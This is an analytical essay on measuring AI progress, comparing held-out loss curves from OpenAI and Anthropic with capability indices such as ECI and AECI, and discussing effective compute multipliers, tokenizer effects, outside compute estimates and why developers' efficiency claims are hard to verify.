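Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. He also compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
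| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. OpenAI probably built them on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones, and most of the difference came from what it did afterwards. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses on Anthropic's own test and scored 130, 133 and 140.

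GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Models with the same loss can therefore differ in capability, and a model with lower loss can even be the less capable one.

Loss still matters. Of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, the model with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A strong pretrained model needs only light post-training to make its knowledge usable, while heavy post-training can make it much more capable.

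Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the size of this second effect in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A linear formula using only this loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

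Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued at a fixed loss. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a mixture of other texts, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for open models.

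Ivanov is not sure the result holds for closed models. The release date also stands in for everything that improved over time and does not show in the loss, so the formula can't separate better reinforcement learning from other changes, such as training aimed at the benchmarks. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the study doesn't measure the gain from introducing reasoning. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months, and the AECI rose by 22 points at almost constant loss.

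The timing of progress also differs between the two measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, traces this acceleration to OpenAI's models and says Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability scores therefore began rising faster while its loss was nearly flat. nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration for each company, so the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has no obvious counterpart in its ECI scores. However, few models have come out since then.

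### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, including the writer's mistakes, while reinforcement learning rewards it only for succeeding. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem one time in ten. It has the knowledge it needs but usually chooses the wrong approach. Reinforcement learning makes the successful approach more likely, perhaps until the model succeeds nine times in ten. The model is then far more useful, although it may have learned very little new about text.

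Held-out loss describes the model before this stage. Measuring it again afterwards would not help much, because the model is no longer trained to predict ordinary text. It might assign a low probability to clumsy code that a human engineer wrote, which would raise its loss.

Averaging loss over tokens hides some abilities even before reinforcement learning. A solution to a hard problem may run to hundreds of tokens, most of them easy to predict from the ones before, but whether it is right can depend on a few choices. If one token in a thousand is such a choice, and a better model raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 2.2 but the average falls by only 0.0022. Slightly better guesses about variable names could lower the average by the same amount.

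Models like o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them try several approaches and correct mistakes. This takes extra compute with each use. Training compute doesn't include it and held-out loss doesn't reflect it, but benchmark scores do. Part of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore comes from letting o3 work longer on each question.

### Tokens and test texts

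The losses of different companies' models are not on the same scale. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

For example, if one model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides a passage into 250 tokens, a loss of 0.904 per token gives a total of 226. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 300 tokens has the same total, so its loss per token is 226/300, or 0.753. On OpenAI's chart, that would place the second model beyond the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, although the two models are equally capable. Even 3% more tokens would lower a loss of 0.904 to 0.878, a drop nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

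The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to the post on Don't Worry About the Vase, there is concern that the chart does not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it probably produces fewer tokens for the same text. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and part of the long flat stretch would be an artifact of the tokenizer change. OpenAI employees responded to the wider criticism by saying that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard, which is true for anyone who has the data and can convert the loss to bits per byte.

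Converting the units does not make the test texts equally difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and a codebase full of repeated patterns is easier to predict than one without them. Kaplan accepts that the heights of the two companies' curves are not comparable and compares only their shapes. But the steepness of a curve also depends on the units, so it is safer to compare when the pace changed than how much it changed. In the example above, the second model's losses are all a sixth lower, so its yearly falls in loss would also be a sixth smaller.

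Companies could instead agree to score their models on one shared text. If they published it in advance, it would soon end up in somebody's training data. Ivanov's approach avoids this by using text newer than any of the models. A company that has kept its old models can also score them on the new text, though they would be at a disadvantage if it mentioned software or events that were not in their training data.

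### How a loss limit could be gamed

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas they usually game a measure to make their models look better. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero in any text that contains a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

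A milder trick would work just as well. Suppose a developer sets aside 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token then gets 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of 0.865, close to GPT-4.5's. The developer could recover the original predictions exactly by blocking that token when running the model.

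An inspector would probably notice some ways of manipulating held-out loss, but others are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering decisions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, lists as one drawback that developers can shift the loss through how they set up training and format the test. For instance, a company could leave most code like its own out of pretraining, measure the loss, and then add that code in a later stage. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score on a particular dataset.

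A company could also keep to the limit honestly and still build more capable models. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies could also keep improving their recipes, so that their models' loss stayed constant while the compute needed to reach it fell. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that such algorithmic progress would accumulate under the limit and be ready for use as soon as somebody broke it.

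A company that wants to report a large effective compute multiplier has an incentive to lower its held-out loss, and it can do so by training on text that resembles the test set.

### From a fall in loss to effective compute

Converting OpenAI's losses into effective compute requires the scaling curve of a baseline recipe on the same test text, which OpenAI has not published. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants cannot be used instead, because their E of 1.69, the lowest loss their formula can predict, is higher than every loss on OpenAI's chart.

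If the baseline's curve is L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), a fall in loss from L₁ to L₂ corresponds to an increase in effective compute of

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a)

The increase depends on E and a, but not on the constant A, which cancels out. For the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, E = 0.5 and a = 0.10 give an increase of (0.404/0.376)^10, or a factor of about 2. With E = 0.7 and a = 0.05, it is (0.204/0.176)^20, or a factor of about 19. These values of E and a are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. The table adds the other two combinations of E and a, and a longer step down to the loss of 0.76.

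| E | a | Increase from 0.904 to 0.876 | Increase from 0.904 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 6,700 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 210,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 19 | 43 billion |

The longer step helps rule out some values. The last combination gives an unremarkable answer for the first step, but it cannot describe the whole range because it implies that OpenAI's effective compute grew 43-billion-fold in two and a half years, which is not believable. The first combination gives a believable 82-fold increase. Many other combinations would also give believable increases, but they would give different answers for each individual model.

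One problem is that a single baseline curve may not describe such a long period. An old recipe with little code in its training data might level off at a loss of 0.7 on OpenAI's code however much compute it used. If a new model reached 0.68, the old recipe could never match it, so the new model's effective compute would be infinite. That result would reflect the amount of code in the old training data more than anything about the new model.

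The same uncertainty affects METR's two slopes. If E = 0.5, a = 0.10 and the loss starts at 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year is a 1.8-fold increase in effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 is a 140-fold increase. If a = 0.15, the larger fall is a 27-fold increase. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy implied growth of about 12-fold a year without post-training, so either 27-fold or 140-fold would be a large jump, but it is much easier to explain a 27-fold increase as a company catching up.

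Even a perfect baseline curve would give only the effective compute. To get the multiplier, an outsider would also need to know how much physical compute each model used. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o. Its recipe was 1.9 times as efficient if its effective compute was 19 times as high, but only a fifth as efficient if its effective compute was twice as high. Without the compute figures, the losses do not show whether OpenAI's recipe got better or worse. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

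For this reason, the flat loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is not evidence that OpenAI's recipes stopped improving. If OpenAI used better recipes to train smaller models that were cheaper to run, loss could have stayed flat while its multiplier rose.

### Matching models on evaluations

A developer can include reinforcement learning in effective compute by matching models on evaluation scores instead of loss. The calculation is the same as before, except that the baseline curve plots score against compute. Suppose again that GPT-4.5 used the same recipe as GPT-4o and ten times as much compute. Ten AECI points would then correspond to a factor of ten in compute. If that rate stayed constant, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to a factor of 10^2.2, or about 160. Matching on loss gives a factor close to 1.

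The factor of 160 includes the gain that loss misses, but it is weakly supported. It relies on extending the baseline 12 points beyond GPT-4.5, and a model without reasoning might never reach o3's score at any size. It also counts the benefit of the extra compute o3 uses for each answer as a gain from training. A fairer comparison would give both models the same compute per question, though GPT-4o could not make good use of the extra compute.

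Evaluations are also better than loss when recipes differ in their training data, because a model trained on text that resembles the test set will have a lower loss on it without being better at much else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore used benchmarks instead of loss to compare model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7.

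Comparing only loss on fixed data would have missed the larger of these two gains. Patel and Han's measure was noisier than loss, and they tried to reduce the noise by repeating runs with different random starting points. They also had to use easy questions, because models this small fail hard ones. A developer cannot use a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP to find out whether a change will help with research mathematics, because the score will be zero with or without the change.

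Results also depend on the choice of evaluation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum essay, adds that measures that agree may share a fault. People write new benchmarks in response to what current models can and cannot do, so an acceleration on two of them could come from how they are built. The essay also argues that neither loss nor the ECI has natural units, so a step from 130 to 140 on the ECI need not be the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150.

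Converting scores to compute solves the problem of units, because the developer only has to find how much compute the baseline needs to reach the same score, but it does not solve the other problems. Kaplan would track a capability index for the finished model, along with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The practical course for a company is to keep using loss for changes to pretraining, where small runs give precise answers, and to measure post-training separately on models large enough to benefit from it. The company could multiply the two resulting multipliers together only if post-training helped the old and new pretrained models equally. Reinforcement learning probably helps a stronger pretrained model more, so the company would have to apply the new post-training to both models to check whether the gains differ.

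## How outside estimates from capability indices differ

Researchers outside the companies can't train small models with a closed recipe, but they can see how the developer's released models score on public benchmarks and estimate how much compute was used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this information to estimate progress in training methods. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

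### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. To put all these models on one scale, Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

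On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 27%, one at 2.0 should score 50%, and one at 2.5 should score 73%. The curve then flattens, and an increase in capability from 3.5 to 4.0 raises the score only from 95% to 98%. The benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes the strongest models, and the researchers need a harder one.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Shared tests make the missing scores less of a problem. If one model took an easy and a medium test, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and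 its slope to 1.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so this steady rise comes from the scores.

The ECI uses the same approach with different units. In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 has exactly 150, so one unit in the paper is roughly 24 ECI points. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian method, which can give the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch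 moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

### Separating compute from better methods

Ho and colleagues then relate each model's capability to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k is how much capability rises with more compute when the recipe stays the same. The term b is the part of capability that compute does not explain, and the paper treats a rise in b over time as algorithmic progress.

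Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a recipe. Three such families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. These families serve the same purpose as a developer's scaling ladder. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points.

Subtracting the gain due to extra compute from the total gain in capability leaves the gain due to better methods. Suppose the best model's capability rises from 2.00 to 2.55 in a year, while training compute grows from 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25 units, which leaves 0.30 units for better methods. Gaining 0.30 units from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.30/0.168)).

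I chose these round numbers to match the paper's results, in which b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The assumed growth in compute is also realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that pretraining compute grows four to five times a year. Together the two factors make effective compute grow about 26-fold a year, compared with 35-fold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The sixfold estimate covers both post-training and better algorithms, for which the policy's combined factor was 8.4.

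### Why the estimate ranges from 1 to 50

The uncertainty around the sixfold figure is very wide, and most of it comes from k.

| Method | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Average k from the three Llama families | 6× (range 1 to 50) |
| k from Llama only | 5× (2 to 10) |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4× (1 to 10) |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20× (7 to 50) |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |
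| One regression on compute and release date | 20× (7 to 40) |
| Models with the highest b, instead of the highest capability | 9× (3 to 40) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the past gains to compute and therefore more to algorithms, and it increases the amount of compute needed to match each unit of the gain attributed to algorithms. Using the k from Llama 3.1 (0.12) instead of the one from Llama 2 (0.20) raises the estimate from 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

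Using all models gives more data but a biased slope. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the recipes' gains. Using the Llama families avoids this problem, but Meta did not design them as a scaling experiment. If a developer trains every size on the same amount of text, the small models are more overtrained than the large ones. The small models then do worse for their compute than the recipe allows, which makes k too high and the estimate of progress too low.

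The paper also compares models directly, by finding later models that reached similar scores with less compute. The estimated efficiency gains range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Individual pairs can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. That would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, if it continued for a year.

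Errors in the scores matter too. Epoch AI gave GPT-4.5 a score of 137.2 in December 2025, with an interval from 131.4 to 139.3. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that interval spans about a sevenfold difference. A trend across many models is more reliable because some of the errors cancel out.

The effect of benchmark choice is harder to average out. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the yearly rise in the best capability was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units. If k and compute growth stayed the same, this range would correspond to efficiency gains of roughly 3 to 10 times a year. Stretching only the top of the capability scale would change the efficiency estimate, because the yearly gains come from the strongest models and k comes from fairly weak ones. If the whole scale were stretched evenly, k would grow along with the yearly gains and the estimate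 would stay the same.

This kind of uneven change can be hard to notice because the ranking of models may stay stable even when the estimated growth rate is unreliable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar capability scale to track the price of AI services at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking, but it moved the estimated yearly rate of price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 log point fall.

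### Two methods, two questions

| | Developer's small runs | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Controlled experiments | Models that companies chose to release |
| Yardstick | Usually held-out loss | Scores on many benchmarks |
| Compute | Known | Mostly estimated |
| Scale | Small runs, extrapolated | Full-size models |
| What the result covers | Usually pretraining | The finished product |

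A developer can change one part of a training recipe and keep the rest the same. Outsiders see models that differ in architecture, data, post-training and size all at once, and they rely on the formula to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of compute. But they observe the models people use, and don't have to extrapolate from runs a hundred thousand times smaller.

The two methods give very different results for OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1. The models have the same held-out loss, so matching on loss gives a multiplier of about 1. On the paper's scale, capability rises from 1.77 to 2.28. At k = 0.168, compute alone would have to grow about 21-fold to produce that rise. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The outside method would therefore give a multiplier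 of about 19. Both figures are right, because the gain came after pretraining.

Neither method counts the compute o1 uses to reason before each answer. Tools can also raise a model's scores without more training, as Epoch AI notes about o3.

Developers generally use small runs to estimate how much compute a change will save in the next pretraining run. Outsiders estimate how much less training compute the industry needs to build a product of a given capability than it needed a year earlier. If pretraining recipes become three times as efficient in a year, and post-training and longer reasoning add another factor of 2, a company that measures loss will report a threefold gain and outsiders will find a sixfold one.

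The two can also differ because of size. Ho and colleagues assume that k stays the same at every scale and over time, because they lacked the data to test this. If new recipes gain more from additional compute than Llama did, the extra gain appears in the formula as a rise in b. Growth in compute then looks like algorithmic progress, as it does when a company keeps comparing its models with an old baseline.

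Outsiders also have to decide which compute belongs to a model. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, that omitted compute equaled about 25% of the pretraining compute. The omission is larger with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, so anyone who ignores the teacher's compute will see a huge apparent gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, though companies don't always say which ones are. Including the known distilled models changed the central estimate only from 6 to 5.

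### Anthropic's disclosure on physical compute

Estimates of closed models' training compute can be badly wrong. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. McCandlish accepted that publishing this information would reduce the company's competitive advantage somewhat.

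The disclosure also affects regulation. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as the starting threshold in SB 53, a California law on large AI models. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, because the higher threshold can miss capable models.

One outside estimate shows how the error can arise. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov explained a guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The 6ND rule gives

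6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Together, the two changes reduce the estimate by a factor of four. Outsiders who start from the hardware also have to guess the number format, because processors perform at least twice as many operations per second at lower precision. Nesov's new figures are still guesses, since Anthropic has given only an upper bound. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

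### What a wrong compute figure does

Suppose a new model performs as well as the baseline recipe would with 10²⁷ FLOP. If outsiders assume that the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they will calculate a multiplier of 3.3. If the developer really used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true multiplier is 12.5. The effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP either way, so the mistake affects only how much of the result outsiders credit to the new recipe.

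A mistake about a single model doesn't necessarily distort the yearly rate of progress. In the next table, effective compute grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, while physical compute doubles.

| Assumed physical compute | First year (FLOP) | Second year (FLOP) | Multipliers | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5, then 12.5 | 5.0× |
| Too high in both years | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.67, then 3.3 | 5.0× |
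| Too high only in the second | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5, then 3.3 | 1.3× |

If outsiders overestimate by the same factor every year, they still get the right growth rate. Their estimate of the growth rate is wrong when that factor changes, for example because a company stops enlarging its training runs and outsiders assume it continued.

The disclosure does not directly correct the sixfold estimate, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2025 and their k comes from Llama models, whose sizes and amounts of training text Meta published. But updating the estimate with 2026 models and the old guesses about Claude would give too low a figure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the models' efficiency. In Ho and colleagues' central estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly rise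 in capability, 0.30 of 0.55 units. If Anthropic's compute has grown more slowly than outsiders assumed, better methods must account for a larger share of the rise in its models' capability.

The best ECI score has also risen faster since the paper. It gained 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year is equivalent to about 13 points. Whether better recipes explain the difference depends partly on Fable's training compute, which Anthropic has not published.

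### How AECI scores unreleased models

A developer can avoid some of these problems by building its own index, such as Anthropic's AECI. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's evaluation of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how the company copied Epoch's code and added its own tests. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

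A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index can score a model from any subset of these benchmarks. Suppose Anthropic has just finished training a model, and it solves 60% of an internal test. Earlier models' results on that test give it a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 2. Solving the formula for capability gives 2.5 + ln(0.6/0.4)/2, or 2.70. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 3.0 and an α of 3, the model scores 30%, which gives 3.0 + ln(0.3/0.7)/3, or 2.72. The company can place the model at about 2.71 without releasing it or running the other tests.

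Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders normally see such a model only months later, so they can't tell much from its release date about when the company made the underlying progress.

Anthropic also knows each model's physical compute. It could estimate k from its own models of different sizes instead of using the Llama value. An index makes this easier than a single benchmark would, because small models can take easy tests and large ones hard tests. The result would still combine pretraining, post-training and time spent reasoning, but would no longer depend on guesses about compute.

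AECI and ECI scores are not strictly comparable, because few results connect the internal tests with the public ones. The scores agree well for older models. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on both, and o3 scores 149 on AECI and 146.8 on ECI. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 also appears in the public index, so the internal tests alone are unlikely to explain it. Radar Digital adds that the AECI results come from different evaluation set-ups, which could explain differences of a few points.

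A company could also watch its index for the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic's policy treats as a danger threshold. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling within two or three months if progress sped up across all new models. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time.

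## Why a developer's claim cannot be checked from public information

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model in a year. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of work on architecture, optimization and training data. To evaluate the result, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. It concluded that it could reach the same capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, which is a compute multiplier above 10.

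Nobody outside Meta can confirm this figure from public information. The argument has four premises, and it applies to any closed developer:

1. A compute multiplier has a definite value only once someone has fixed the baseline, the yardstick, the scale of the comparison and the data from the training runs.
2. Closed developers do not publish all of these together.
3. A released model does not reveal them.
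4. Outsiders cannot rerun the old and new recipes at the scale of the largest models.

If all four hold, outsiders cannot confirm the multiplier. It could still be right, and Meta's figure could even be too low.

### Ten times less compute than what?

Meta's description fits at least two calculations. The company may have trained small models with both recipes and compared the two curves. Or it may have trained small models with only the new recipe, extended their curve to Maverick's level of performance, and compared the result with the compute it used to train Maverick.

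The second calculation would count any overtraining of Maverick as progress. In the earlier example of a model with 20 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, overtraining alone raised the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.7. Compared with a baseline overtrained that much, a recipe that was 6 times as efficient would appear more than 10 times as efficient.

Even a loose claim such as "over an order of magnitude" can depend on the choice of baseline and yardstick, because these choices can change a multiplier by more than a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues' growing model was 20 times as efficient as GPT-3 on benchmarks, and 1.8 times as efficient as their own well-tuned baseline on loss. If the new recipe is far better, the claim might be true for every reasonable baseline and yardstick.

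Scale can matter as much. Forethought cites the MIT team's estimates that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 91-fold at the compute used to train the original Transformer in 2017. "Over an order of magnitude" is false at the smallest of these scales and an understatement at the largest. The objection would succeed if a developer published multipliers for several baselines, yardsticks and scales, and all of them were above 10.

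### What developers publish

Meta's text names the old model and outlines the method, but it does not give the sizes of the small models, the test that defined "performance" or the results of the runs. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article, lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

The article also reports that Muse Spark itself matches Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. This differs from Meta's claim, which compared what its recipes could do. Meta's text does not give the amount of compute used for Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) kept closer to Meta's wording and attributed the claim to the company, and a journalist can do little more than that.

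Microsoft AI's report comes closer to full disclosure, but its test texts are private. Anthropic begins *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, by admitting that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It introduces three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. None is a compute multiplier. In November, Davidson was still asking companies to publish the data for a comparison at constant compute.

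The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are a more serious challenge to the premise about secrecy. Each series uses one fixed measure to compare several years of models. But neither company published the compute for each model or a baseline's scaling curve, and without that curve the same fall in loss can correspond to very different increases in effective compute. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the improvements to pretraining in 2026 were worth a factor of about 3, but someone who assumed a different curve could defend a different number.

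Outsiders can still use a loss series to detect some false claims. Suppose a company claimed its pretraining recipe had become ten times as efficient, but its loss on the same text had not changed. If the claim were true, its latest model would have needed only a tenth as much compute as the previous one. Anyone with good evidence that the company had used as much compute as before could reject the claim.

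Open developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, are the clearest exception because they publish detailed reports on their architectures and training methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists changes from such reports, including the Muon optimizer and a model with 384 experts. It credits Muon with a gain of about 2. Outsiders can try these changes in their own small runs, as several teams did with Muon.

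The comment also gives an example of how much a published report can leave unexplained. Gopher, a model from 2021, matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag. It used roughly a tenth of their compute, even though DeepMind had sized it by the 2020 rules. The commenter found almost nothing among the algorithms in the Gopher paper that seemed to explain the gap. Better training text is a likely explanation, and even open developers often don't disclose their training text.

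### One model, two possible histories

Suppose a developer says its new model has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer could have used 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 10, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 40. Users would get equally good answers either way.

Outsiders could not check the claim even if they had the model's weights, because they could count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. A model with 325 billion active parameters takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 13 trillion tokens and about 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 51 trillion.

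Outsiders have some indirect evidence. Larger models cost more to run, so the price and speed of a service give some idea of the model's size. Estimating the size also requires the company's profit margin and the share of its hardware's capacity that it uses. Nesov first assumed a share of 0.6 to 0.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's disclosure on physical compute, Nesov calculated that a model half the size would fit the same prices if the share was about 0.3.

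If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Halving the estimate of a model's size therefore cuts the estimated compute to a quarter, which raises a multiplier of 10 to 40 for the same effective compute. Prices can rule out extreme cases, since a company is unlikely to keep selling a model at a small fraction of what it costs to run. A model with 325 to 650 billion parameters (the upper figure is Nesov's original one), trained on 60 to 120 tokens per parameter, would have used between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For an effective compute of 10²⁷, the multiplier would be between 3.3 and 26. That excludes 40, but at 40 tokens per parameter the smaller model would have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a multiplier of 40 would be possible again.

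Hardware sets an upper limit on physical compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* tracks the largest data centers and the share of the world's AI computing power that leading companies use. According to gw, outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. If a company runs 100,000 processors, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed for 100 days, it can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP must then have a multiplier of at least 2.9, or 1.4 if the company used a number format that doubles the speed.

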